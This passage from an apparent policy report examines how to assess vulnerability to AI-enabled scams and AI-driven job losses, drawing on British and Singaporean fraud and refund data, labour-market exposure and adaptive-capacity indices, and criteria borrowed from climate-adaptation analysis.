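Having someone to ask probably helps people avoid scams. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or older, who often relied on people they trusted to spot scams. The scam compounds prefer lonely targets, which suggests that scammers have noticed this too. Voice cloning can weaken this defence because the caller may sound like a trusted grandson. Singapore has a telephone helpline that can substitute for a trusted person. It gets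 about 500 calls a day, and 84% of its callers want to check whether something is a scam.

Experience with technology seems to change which scams people fall for more than it prevents them from being scammed. For example, some teenagers in Singapore, who have used phones all their lives, still pay for trading cards that never arrive.

### Payment: stopping a victim who believes the story

If people cannot reliably spot a scam, the bank may have to stop the payment. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the California study had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

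Instant payments leave little time to stop a fraud. About 80% of the money that British victims were tricked into sending in 2025 went through Faster Payments, which moves money between banks almost immediately. Banks can slow down the riskiest payments without slowing down everyone's. Singapore's major banks now impose a waiting period when someone raises their transfer limit, and they hold or block payments that would drain a large account. Customers there have also locked nearly S$49 billion so that it cannot be moved online.

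British banks check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed. This helps against scammers who pose as a real firm or official and supply their own account number. Losses from such scams fell from more than £210 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. But the check is useless if the victim knows whom they are paying and is wrong about what they will get. Losses from fake goods, investments and romances, and from fees for prizes and loans that never come, rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. These scams also benefit most from an AI that can keep up a friendly conversation for months.

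Unlike software, branch staff can intervene in person when they suspect a scam. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, they call the police while the customer is still at the counter. Staff made 12,034 such calls in 2025 and, by the industry's own estimate, saved customers £58.8 million. People who bank only by phone do not have this protection. In Singapore, scammers increasingly bypass the banks by telling victims to hand over cash, gold or luxury watches in person.

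### Refunds in the UK

In October 2024, the UK began requiring payment firms to refund most consumers who are tricked into authorising a payment. In June 2026, Seers reported for Reuters that the UK was still the only country to do so. The firm that sends the money and the firm that receives it each pay half, up to a total of £85,000. They may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse if the customer was careless. The rule does not cover payments abroad or, in most cases, payments to a cryptocurrency exchange or to the victim's own account elsewhere.

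Three published refund rates cover different sets of losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money in qualifying claims. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, puts the rate at 65% of what consumers lost through Faster Payments, including many scams that the rule excludes. UK Finance's rate, which also covers businesses and payments abroad, is 61%. An assessor measuring residual harm needs the 61% rate, because victims whose claims do not qualify have still lost the money.

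The refund rate also varies by type of scam. These are UK Finance's figures for 2025, with the residual loss calculated from them:

| Type of scam | Cases | Gross loss | Share returned | Residual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | 175,809 | £118.1 million | 78% | £26 million |
| Investments | 14,893 | £221.5 million | 48% | £115 million |
| Romance | 6,335 | £39.2 million | 67% | £13 million |
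| All authorised payment scams | 248,070 | £576.4 million | 61% | £222 million |

Investment scams account for 6% of cases, 38% of gross loss and 52% of residual loss. A government that set its priorities by the number of cases would concentrate on purchase scams and miss most of the residual loss.

### Did the refund rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics compared the first year of the rule with 2023. It found that the value of scam payments through Faster Payments had fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and that the refund rate had risen from 54%. However, UK Finance reported a 19% rise in losses from authorised scams in 2025.

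Most of the disagreement is about dates. Frontier Economics used the date the victim paid, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim, as UK Finance (2026) explained in its response. Someone who paid into a fake fund in early 2024 and found out in 2025 counts towards 2025 in UK Finance's figures, although the rule did not exist when they paid. Frontier Economics avoids this problem, but it had to leave out scams discovered after more than six months. Its result is therefore least informative about investment scams, which cause about half of the residual loss.

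It is also hard to prove that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm at once and left no control group. Frontier Economics argues mainly that the firms with the highest fraud rates, which had the most to lose from paying refunds, improved the most. But firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve in the next anyway. The interviews are more persuasive. One firm that had not previously taken part in the voluntary refund scheme said the new rule was the main reason it invested in fraud controls, including holding risky payments.

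Some fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses on payments abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If all of that increase was displaced from Faster Payments, it would offset more than half of the £73 million.

Even with these doubts, the British evidence suggests that making banks bear the cost of refunds gives them a reason to block scam payments. The invented example of two countries left out this incentive, and refunds there did nothing to deter scammers because the banks bore the cost. The incentive was newest for receiving banks, which had seldom had to pay when a scammer used one of their accounts. Before the rule, the worst of them took in 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their total payments.

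Critics of refunds worry that customers will become careless. The PSR sees no sign of this, and firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, though that figure also depends on how strict the firms are. Low awareness of the rule is a better reason to doubt that it made people careless. In a survey cited by Frontier Economics, only 24% of consumers knew about it. The question will need revisiting if the rule becomes better known.

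Frontier Economics estimates that the rule also costs firms an extra £44–56 million a year in prevention and paperwork, which is less than the fall in fraud, but not by much. The PSR planned to begin a formal consultation on changes in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### Singapore's shared liability, and the scams it leaves out

Singapore's rule is narrower. Under its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, a bank pays for certain phishing losses if it failed to carry out specified duties, such as alerting the customer to a transaction. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company did not, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. Unlike the British rule, this gives telephone companies a reason to block fake messages.

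Singapore's shared liability framework is meant for scams in which the scammer steals login details and makes the payment. But in 80.8% of the scams that police recorded there in the first half of 2026, the victim made the transfer. Phishing accounted for only S$9.6 million of the S$410.6 million in losses, so the framework could have covered at most about 2% of the money. An assessor who recorded only that Singapore has shared liability would greatly overestimate how many victims it helps.

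Singapore's police also report that they "recovered" S$97.7 million in those six months. According to a footnote, this is money they froze in scammers' accounts, which is not the same as money returned to victims. Subtracting it from the losses would understate the residual harm.

Losses in Singapore have fallen since 2024, but this is weak evidence that any one measure worked. Within about a year, the country introduced limits on SIM cards, restrictions on people who lend their bank accounts to scammers, new login methods and caning.

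### Police capacity and the scam compounds

Most scammers who target Singapore are abroad, so its police can freeze accounts and arrest local helpers but seldom reach the organisers. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, whose managers arrange protection from local authorities. They cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are caught.

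A contextual assessment of one country can easily miss dangers that originate in another. Weak law enforcement in Myanmar exposes pensioners in Manchester to fraud, and better British policing will not remove that danger. Weak enforcement also harms the people inside Myanmar's scam compounds, who are not counted in the loss figures.

Cooperation between countries has had some success. In one operation in 2026, police in ten jurisdictions arrested 3,000 people and seized about S$207 million. AI may make such police operations harder. In a division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues studied, 87% of the staff did scripted chatting that software could take over. A syndicate that replaced them would traffic fewer people, but police would no longer have a crowded building to find.

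Estimated savings can be a misleading measure of police performance. The UK's specialist payment-fraud unit estimates that it saved £273 million in 2025, four times as much as the year before. Such a large change probably reflects a few large cases more than the unit's capacity.

### Rich countries lose more, but are they more vulnerable?

Singapore has some of the world's most thorough defences against fraud, yet its recorded losses in 2025 were about S$150 (well over US$100) per inhabitant, compared with about US$60 in the United States and US$25 in the UK. Differences in counting account for some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain why a country with such good institutions has the highest losses of the three. Singapore's people are rich, nearly all of them are online, and they report scams to a police force that they expect to act.

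Ranking countries by recorded losses would therefore put many of the best-protected ones at the top. An assessor of contextual vulnerability would worry more about a country where millions of people have just begun to pay by phone, the banks have few fraud controls, and people don't expect the police to help. The order also reversed in the two-country example, where a wider campaign alone was enough to change it.

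The World Bank's Global Findex, a survey of how adults around the world save, borrow and pay, can show where many people are new to digital payments. Its 2021 edition also measured whether mobile-money account holders in sub-Saharan Africa could use their accounts without help. Someone who has to give an agent their phone and PIN is relying on that agent's honesty. But the survey mainly covers access and use and does not record how much banks refund, so it can identify newcomers who are exposed but cannot confirm that they have the least protection.

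Refund rules do not separate rich countries from poor ones either. Only the UK requires refunds for authorised payments, so the United States scores no better on this indicator than the poorest country in the world. If poorer newcomers are less protected than Americans, the cause must be something else, such as weaker bank controls or smaller savings. Scammers in the compounds tend to drop poor targets, which suggests that the losses have not yet reached these newcomers. Weaker protection is plausible, but nobody can verify it until more countries publish how much victims lose and get back.

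### Which indicators the evidence supports

| Indicator | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all scam losses that victims get back | Supported | Measures part of the residual harm directly, if it includes claims that do not qualify for a refund |
| Scam money received per million of payments, by bank | Supported | Differed 25- to 40-fold between British firms and shows where scammers find accounts |
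| Liability of sending and receiving banks | Some support | Fraud fell and refunds rose in the UK, but without a control group |
| Age | Supported for size of loss only | Older victims lose far more per case; there is little evidence that they are deceived more often |
| Having someone to ask | Some support | Focus groups and scammers' own targeting agree, but no test against recorded losses |
| Holds on unusual payments | Assumed | Good reasons and firms' own accounts, but no separate test |
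| Police capacity | Assumed | Most figures are the agencies' own estimates, and many scammers are abroad |
| New users of digital payments | Assumed | Shows exposure; data on losses and refunds are missing |
| Attendance at awareness training | Not supported | Trained listeners did no better with AI voices, in one very small test |
| Number of AI-related complaints | Unsuitable | Depends on whether victims noticed or mentioned AI |

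The first two indicators come from data that banks already hold, so a regulator could publish them without a new survey. The PSR also plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use to reach victims. If it does, an assessor could compare platforms as well as banks, and see whether firms that pay nothing towards refunds do less to keep scammers out.

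## AI-driven labour shocks: exposed jobs and the capacity to absorb their loss

Job losses from AI are harder to measure than scam losses, which banks can count, because nobody counts the jobs that employers decide not to advertise. Assessors therefore rely more on estimates of which jobs AI could affect. Researchers have produced many such estimates, which readers often mistake for forecasts of unemployment.

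### How researchers score a job

Most scores begin with a list of the tasks in an occupation. Researchers judge how well AI could do each task and then average the results. The table shows this for a receptionist with five tasks, using invented scores and two common methods.

| Task | Could AI do it? (0 to 1) | Could AI halve the time it takes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing routine letters | 0.8 | Yes, with a chatbot alone (1) |
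| Booking appointments | 0.7 | Yes, with extra software (0.5) |
| Answering common questions by phone | 0.6 | Yes, with extra software (0.5) |
| Greeting visitors | 0.2 | No (0) |
| Handling parcels | 0.1 | No (0) |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, uses the 0-to-1 scale in its 2025 index, which Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) present in *Generative AI and jobs*. They started with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations and combined a survey of 1,640 workers with expert judgements and AI modelling.

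The ILO also looks at how much the scores vary within a job. The receptionist's five tasks average 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If every task scored 0.48, the standard deviation would be zero. The ILO's highest category, Gradient 4, is for jobs with a high average and little variation, where AI could do nearly everything. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) cites American data that give this approach some support. Demand for labour fell as average exposure rose, but was higher where exposure varied more between tasks.

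*Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25% of the world's workers have jobs with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the highest exposure category. UN News (2025) reports that this category includes 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's, largely because women hold more of the clerical jobs.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues devised the other method for American jobs. A task gets a full point if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and half a point if that would require extra software.

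Both averages in the table weight every task equally. If the receptionist spends half her day greeting visitors and an eighth on each of her other tasks, weighting by time cuts the ILO-style average from 0.48 to about 0.38.

### Exposure is not expected job loss

A score of 0.48 for receptionists means that AI overlaps with about half of what they do, not that 48% of them will lose their jobs. In outcome assessment terms, the score shows whether the hazard can reach a job but does not measure sensitivity.

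Even if AI can do a receptionist's work, a clinic may keep her because patients like to see a person, or it may give her the billing as well. Demand for work can also rise when AI makes it cheaper. However, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler cite a study that found demand for freelance writers and translators collapsed after ChatGPT's launch.

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of these measures, stresses that they capture technical feasibility. It describes an audit of 844 tasks in which 1,500 workers were asked which ones they wanted AI to do. The review argues that scores that leave out workers' preferences will overestimate job loss wherever workers control how they work. That is plausible for a self-employed lawyer, but a call-centre worker's preferences may make little difference.

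Exposure predicts who uses AI. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a correlation of about 0.67 between Eloundou's exposure scores and workers' actual adoption. But those scores measure exposure to models of GPT-4's generation, which could not work through long tasks as current AI agents do.

Newer measures include the Anthropic Economic Index, which records which tasks people bring to the AI model Claude and whether they ask it to do the task or help with it. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores occupations by their risk from AI agents. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it puts 84 of 236 occupations above its threshold for moderate risk by 2026, including medical records specialists and project managers. It presents the scores as an early warning, but an occupation can cross the threshold without anyone losing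 work.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and updated a year later, provides the best-known evidence of AI's actual effects on employment. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

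Total employment among young workers fell by only 1.9%, because less exposed occupations grew, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. Experienced workers in exposed occupations showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not leave or lose them more often than before. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly ask it for help.

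Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, so anything else that hurt young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, could produce the same pattern. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample of firms it shrank from 19 to 6, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. However, AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education, so this adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect.

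Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them has since fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations. Of those points, 13 reversed the boom and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. The decline has continued for more than three years since the boom unwound, so a return to normal does not fully explain it.

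Other researchers dispute the role of AI. Frank and colleagues found that prospects in exposed jobs were already getting worse before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and weak hiring of junior staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow their method with payroll data and still found a link with AI. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements instead.

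Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined summer 2026, when they expected any effect of AI on new graduates to be large enough to detect. Unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 did not rise significantly compared with previous summers, with older graduates, or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

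Both results could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the payrolls of exposed occupations, but she is not unemployed. She loses pay and experience, which an unemployment rate does not measure. The national survey Fairlie and Wu use also includes few people in such a narrow group, so they could have missed a moderate increase in unemployment.

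### Layoffs and what follows them

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that, by late 2026, the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers behind the estimate say the shortfall comes from employers not hiring people in the first place, which fits the payroll data. But the 2005–2019 trend is a weak baseline, and the researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

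Employers' own explanations are less reliable. They cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, or more than 13,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a Goldman Sachs figure of only about 1,200 for October. The counts may use different definitions, but firms may also blame AI because it is more flattering than blaming weak sales.

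How people fare after a layoff is a better indication of vulnerability. Lichtenberg describes Goldman's analysis of a government survey of displaced workers, which found that those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than the others. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 or older and three for younger people. Goldman also found that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. That estimate is probably less reliable, because the survey dates from January 2026, when few people who lost their jobs in 2025 had been out of them for a year.

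In Goldman's longer record, which goes back to 1979, workers who lost their jobs to technology lost about half as much in earnings over the next ten years if they were young, had a degree or lived in a city.

Young people therefore look vulnerable in hiring data but resilient in layoff data, so an assessor who looked only at displaced workers would miss young people who were never hired.

### Pairing exposure with the capacity to adapt

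Manning and Aguirre combine a measure of exposure with conditions that exist before any layoff. They score 356 occupations, which cover 95.9% of the US workforce, on four components of adaptive capacity:

| Component | How they measure it | Evidence they cite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings | Median wealth, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | People with savings can afford to search for longer |
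| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score | Displaced Americans aged 55–64 were 16 points less likely to find new work than those aged 35–44 |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones | Skills that were 10 points more transferable went with 1–4% smaller earnings losses |
| Local labour market | Jobs per square mile in the areas where the occupation's workers live | Displaced Swedes lost much more in sparsely populated areas |

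The formula for transferable skills is:

Tᵢ = Σⱼ [Eⱼ × Sᵢⱼ × (1 + gⱼ)] ÷ Σⱼ [Eⱼ × (1 + gⱼ)]

Here Eⱼ is the number of jobs in another occupation, Sᵢⱼ is how similar its skills and activities are to those of the worker's current occupation, and gⱼ is its projected growth over ten years. Suppose a secretary could move into either of two occupations with a million jobs each. One has a similarity of 0.9 and will shrink by 10%, while the other has a similarity of 0.5 and will grow by 10%. Her score is (0.81 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.68. It would be 0.70 if neither occupation changed size, so the growth forecasts make little difference.

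Manning and Aguirre then put the four components on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and convert the result to a percentile. General secretaries score 14%, meaning their average capacity is higher than that of only 14% of American workers. Marketing managers are about as exposed as secretaries (60% compared with 59%), but they rank at the very top for capacity.

Exposure to AI and the capacity to absorb job loss tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million of these workers, or 4.2% of the whole workforce, are in the lowest quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 9.3 million would be in both groups.

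These 6.1 million people work in ten occupations. More than four-fifths of them are general office clerks (2.5 million), general secretaries (1.7 million) or medical secretaries (831,000). Women make up 86% of the total (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). Raising the cut-off from 25% to 30% would add about 1.3 million people, most of them receptionists, who score 30% and so fall just outside the lowest quarter.

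The places with the largest shares of these workers are college towns such as Laramie in Wyoming, state capitals such as Frankfort in Kentucky, and small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state governments employ many clerks. But the share ranges only from 2.4% to 6.9% across 927 areas, and nine-tenths of them fall between 3.1% and 5.2%. A programme for office clerks would therefore reach these workers much more efficiently than one for selected towns.

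San Francisco shows why it is useful to consider exposure and capacity together. Many Bay Area occupations are highly exposed to AI agents, but only 3.4% of San Francisco's workers combine high exposure with low capacity to absorb job loss, below the average of 3.9%. An assessor who considered only exposure would probably send help to San Francisco before Laramie.

### What the American index leaves out

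Manning and Aguirre state that their index does not predict who will lose a job. They chose its components based on research on earlier job losses, but have not tested whether the index itself predicts how well people recover. Goldman's findings on age and city life offer some independent support.

The index also gives each occupation a single score, so a secretary with a rich husband and one with three children and no savings count as equally able to cope. Counting either everyone in a country or no one as vulnerable has the same problem. For some occupations, the savings estimates may be based on as few as 15 people.

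More seriously, when the formula accounts for skills, it does not give less weight to jobs exposed to AI. A secretary's skills are probably most useful in other clerical jobs, which AI also threatens, so her real options may be worse than her score suggests.

Finally, the index counts a young workforce as a strength. That is reasonable for people who lose a job, but new graduates who cannot find a first job need a separate measure. Manning and Aguirre's main results changed little when they included workers under 25, but that version still covered only people in work.

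### Rich countries have more exposed jobs and more capacity

According to the ILO's index, 34% of jobs in high-income countries have some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. Richer countries have more office workers and more means to help those who lose their jobs.

Suppose one in ten exposed workers loses a year's pay. A rich country with 34% exposure would lose 34 years of pay per 1,000 workers, and benefits that replaced 60% of it would leave a residual loss of 13.6 years. A poor country with 11% exposure and no benefits would lose 11 years. The rich country has about three times the exposure, but its residual loss is only about a quarter larger. Each worker who loses a job in the poor country loses the full year's pay, compared with 40% of it in the rich country.

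The *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is the most cited measure of national capacity. It scores 174 countries from 0 to 1 on four dimensions, using data available in 2023.

| Dimension | Some of its indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Digital infrastructure | Internet access and cost, secure servers, online public services |
| Human capital and labour market | Schooling, digital skills, retraining, workers' mobility between regions, social protection |
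| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending, AI patents, credit, trade barriers |
| Regulation and ethics | Adaptable laws, effective government |

Rich countries dominate the top of the IMF's AI Preparedness Index. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* gives scores of 0.80 for Singapore, 0.49 for India and 0.38 for Bangladesh. There are exceptions, such as Rwanda, which the World Bank says scores higher than many far richer countries.

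But the index measures readiness to adopt AI, not readiness to absorb job losses. Social protection is one of eleven indicators in one of four equally weighted dimensions, so its weight is 1/44. A country that went from protecting nobody to protecting everybody would gain only about 0.02. Denmark and the United States score almost the same (0.78 and 0.77), although Denmark is much more generous to people who lose their jobs. A country could become more vulnerable as its score rises if employers adopt AI faster and the government does nothing for displaced workers.

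Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that even in poor countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, while many workers whom AI could help do not. Employers can therefore replace the first group quickly, and these countries could lose jobs before their productivity rises. Office jobs are also a large share of their good jobs, and have often been women's way into secure employment.

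The same researchers warn that standard scores exaggerate exposure in poor countries. Workers there do less analytical work than people with the same job title in richer countries, so a score based on tasks done in Poland may be much more accurate for an accountant in Warsaw than for one in a small African firm.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) reached a similar conclusion about inequality in December 2025. In a presentation of its report *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025) describes a capability gap between countries in who benefits from AI and a vulnerability gap in who can cope with the damage. Rich countries can pay for retraining, while Viet Nam and the Philippines could face job losses without the public money to respond. The report's summary page adds that an estimated 88% of jobs in India are informal. People in such jobs rarely have unemployment insurance.

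The UNDP report's concern about starting conditions is well founded, but its evidence of harm so far is thin. Its press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), says youth employment is already falling in highly exposed jobs. The presentation shows that this result comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' American data, and advises caution.

### What prolonged the China shock

An earlier labour shock provides better evidence on which local conditions matter. Chinese exports grew rapidly in the 1990s and even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In studies from 2013 onward, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market. A zone's exposure depended on which industries it already had. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand,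 the economists looked at China's exports to other rich countries.

Employment fell in the exposed zones, and a 2021 study found that it was still depressed in 2019, nearly a decade after the shock had levelled off. The damage was worse in zones that had started with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries. Relatively few people moved away. Government payments rose only modestly, and most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older people.

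In 2025, Autor, Dorn and Hanson published a further study with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler that followed individual workers. It found that the number of jobs in the exposed zones recovered after 2010, but largely because new people took service jobs. Many of them had been too young to work when the factories closed. The former factory workers mostly did not share in the recovery. An assessor who tracked only the number of jobs in each zone would have concluded that these places had coped.

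These studies compare conditions before a shock with harm over many years, which is close to the validation that most vulnerability indices lack. But the conditions may not all apply to AI. Degrees may protect people less when the exposed jobs require one. Factory closures also hit whole towns at once, whereas vulnerable office clerks are spread fairly evenly across the United States, so their job losses are less likely to hurt local shops and lower house prices.

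Displaced workers are more likely to find new jobs in a varied local economy. Laramie has plenty of graduates but depends heavily on its university. If the university cut its clerical staff, those clerks would have few other large employers to apply to.

### If AI affects most occupations at once

Past labour shocks left most of the economy unaffected, so a factory worker whose plant closed could in principle become a driver or a clerk. If AI affects most occupations at once, displaced workers may have far fewer jobs to move into, and evidence from past shocks could understate how hard it will be for them to find new work.

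The transferable skills score is a weighted average, so it doesn't change if every occupation shrinks by the same proportion. If half of all jobs disappeared in every occupation, the secretary would still score 0.68, although she would be competing for half as many jobs. The final index would not change either, because it ranks occupations against one another. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that historical relationships may not hold if AI reshapes the whole economy.

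So far, the shock has been much narrower. In August 2026, Goldman found the effects limited to a small set of industries and workers, according to Wilkins, though by late October it also saw them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services. AI is also improving quickly, so the narrow early effects are only weak evidence that the shock will stay narrow over the next few years.

A broad shock would make some indicators less useful than others. Savings and unemployment benefits pay the rent whatever caused the job loss, although savings may run out during a longer search, and a government would have to support more people with less tax from wages. Transferable skills and a dense job market help mainly by making it easier to find another job, so they help less when there are few vacancies. An assessor could account for this by also tracking vacancies per unemployed person.

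The policy response would also have to change. Irwin and Brown cite an essay in which Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy, argues that governments should prioritise full employment over cash payments. He wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. In a broad shock, that would probably help more than training secretaries for other jobs that employers are also cutting.

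### Indicators of the capacity to absorb job losses

| Indicator | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household savings | Supported for coping | Savings limit hardship and allow a longer search, but seldom lead to better pay |
| Unemployment insurance coverage | Supported for coping | Replaces lost income; effects on later pay are small and mixed |
| Age | Supported, in two directions | Older people recover more slowly from layoffs; young people suffer first when hiring slows |
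| Variety of local industries | Supported by an earlier shock | The China shock did more damage in specialised areas |
| Density of the local job market | Supported by earlier job losses | Displaced workers lost less in cities, but a broad shock could weaken this advantage |
| Transferable skills | Some support | Helped in the past, but similar jobs may be exposed too |
| Education | Both ways | Protected areas from the China shock, but AI-exposed jobs often require degrees |
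| Hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Supported as an early warning | Fell before any widespread layoffs, though AI may not be the only cause |
| Job exposure scores | Supported for exposure only | Predict the use of AI better than the loss of jobs |
| AI Preparedness Index | Unsuitable | Mostly measures readiness to adopt AI |
| Layoffs that employers attribute to AI | Unsuitable | Depends on what firms choose to say, and misses jobs they never fill |

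Savings and insurance can help people cope with losing a job without improving their recovery. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search longer for work but did not noticeably raise their later wages. Nine extra weeks of unemployment benefits raised later wages by 0.5% in Austria, while a German study found that longer benefits lowered them. A government that judged unemployment insurance by people's next salary could wrongly conclude that it had failed, even if its main benefit was helping people buy food while they were out of work.

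For unemployment insurance, an assessor should measure the share of unemployed people who receive payments and how much of their former pay these replace. The IMF's indicator of social protection is too broad, because it also counts people covered by other schemes, such as pensions. Legal coverage of employees overstates protection, because many countries require a work history to qualify. In those countries, a graduate who has never found a job would get nothing, even if every employee is insured.

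Average savings can be misleading too, because they rise when rich households get richer. The share of households that could pay three months of rent and bills without wages is a better measure. A survey could report it separately for office clerks and secretaries, whose savings matter more to this assessment than those of marketing managers.

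## Which indicators to measure, for whom and for what decision

A survey of how many office clerks could live for three months without wages would help a labour ministry but would be almost useless to a bank regulator. An indicator is worth paying for only if some result would change what somebody does. The ministry can check this quickly by imagining the best and worst plausible results. If it would fund the same retraining scheme either way, it can skip the survey.

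### Impact analysis or capacity analysis

Climate planners distinguish between impact analysis, which estimates past or future harm, and capacity analysis, which looks at people's ability to prevent harm or adapt to it. An outcome assessment is an impact analysis that subtracts adaptation, and a contextual assessment is mostly capacity analysis. Hinkel and his colleague Alexander Bisaro developed criteria for choosing between the two, which the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research presents in a table. This is a condensed version:

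| Criterion | Favours impact analysis | Favours capacity analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is deciding | Private actor | Public actor |
| Scale | Global to regional | National to household |
| Time horizon | Future | Present |
| Level of development | High | Low |
| Money, time and data | Plentiful | Scarce |
| Taking part by those affected | Less suitable | More suitable |

The institute calls these criteria tentative and expects most decisions to need some of both. It also suggests paying more attention to capacity the more the size of the harm depends on social factors. For example, climate change is expected to increase deaths from diarrhoea, but the main cause of these deaths is a lack of clean water and sanitation, so improving those services would save more lives than improving rainfall forecasts.

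PROVIA (2013), guidance from a UN research programme on adaptation, suggests that assessors look first for credible studies of future harm, failing that for a model that could project it, and failing that for records of past harm that researchers could try to explain. If there are none, the assessor has to rely on indicators alone. Banks record fraud losses and payroll companies record employment, but nobody records how many votes a false story changed. Assessors of disinformation therefore depend most on indicators, although the evidence for their indicators is the weakest.

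### A developer, a regulator and a ministry

A developer might plan to release a model next month that can clone voices in 40 languages. Because the developer is a private company with plenty of money and customers all over the world, the criteria favour impact analysis. But the criteria were written for private actors such as a ski resort owner who wants to know how less snow will affect her own business. Most of the harm from voice cloning would fall on people other than the developer, so it has less reason to estimate that harm carefully.

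The estimate will also depend heavily on how well the developer expects others to respond. PROVIA describes a model of sea-level rise in the EU in which higher dikes and restored beaches reduced the projected damage by a factor of ten to a hundred. The developer should check what banks and telephone companies already do to stop voice scams in the places where people speak the 40 languages, rather than assume that every bank will quickly learn to stop them. If few banks in some of those places hold unusual payments, the developer could delay voice cloning in the languages spoken there.

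A finance regulator is a public body working at national level, so most of the criteria favour capacity analysis. But it also has plenty of data and can order banks to provide more. According to a PROVIA summary table, public bodies can use impact methods alongside capacity indicators, and this regulator should use both. To decide which banks to inspect and whether to change the refund rules, it needs to know how much scam money each bank receives and what share of their losses victims recover. National trust surveys would help very little with either decision.

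The criteria conflict for a ministry planning a ten-year budget. Its long horizon favours impact analysis, while its public role and national scale favour capacity analysis. Uncertainty is a good reason to choose capacity analysis. PROVIA warns that when the future is very uncertain, the results of an impact analysis may not justify its cost, and a ten-year forecast of which jobs AI will replace would be mostly guesswork. Without such a forecast, the ministry can still measure how many households have savings and how many unemployed people receive benefits.

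These figures would still give only a rough picture, because people do not always use the capacity they have. If half of those entitled to unemployment benefit never claim it, the ministry needs to find out why before it raises the payments. PROVIA recommends studying behaviour and institutions once there is a specific decision to make.

### Present weakness and future capacity

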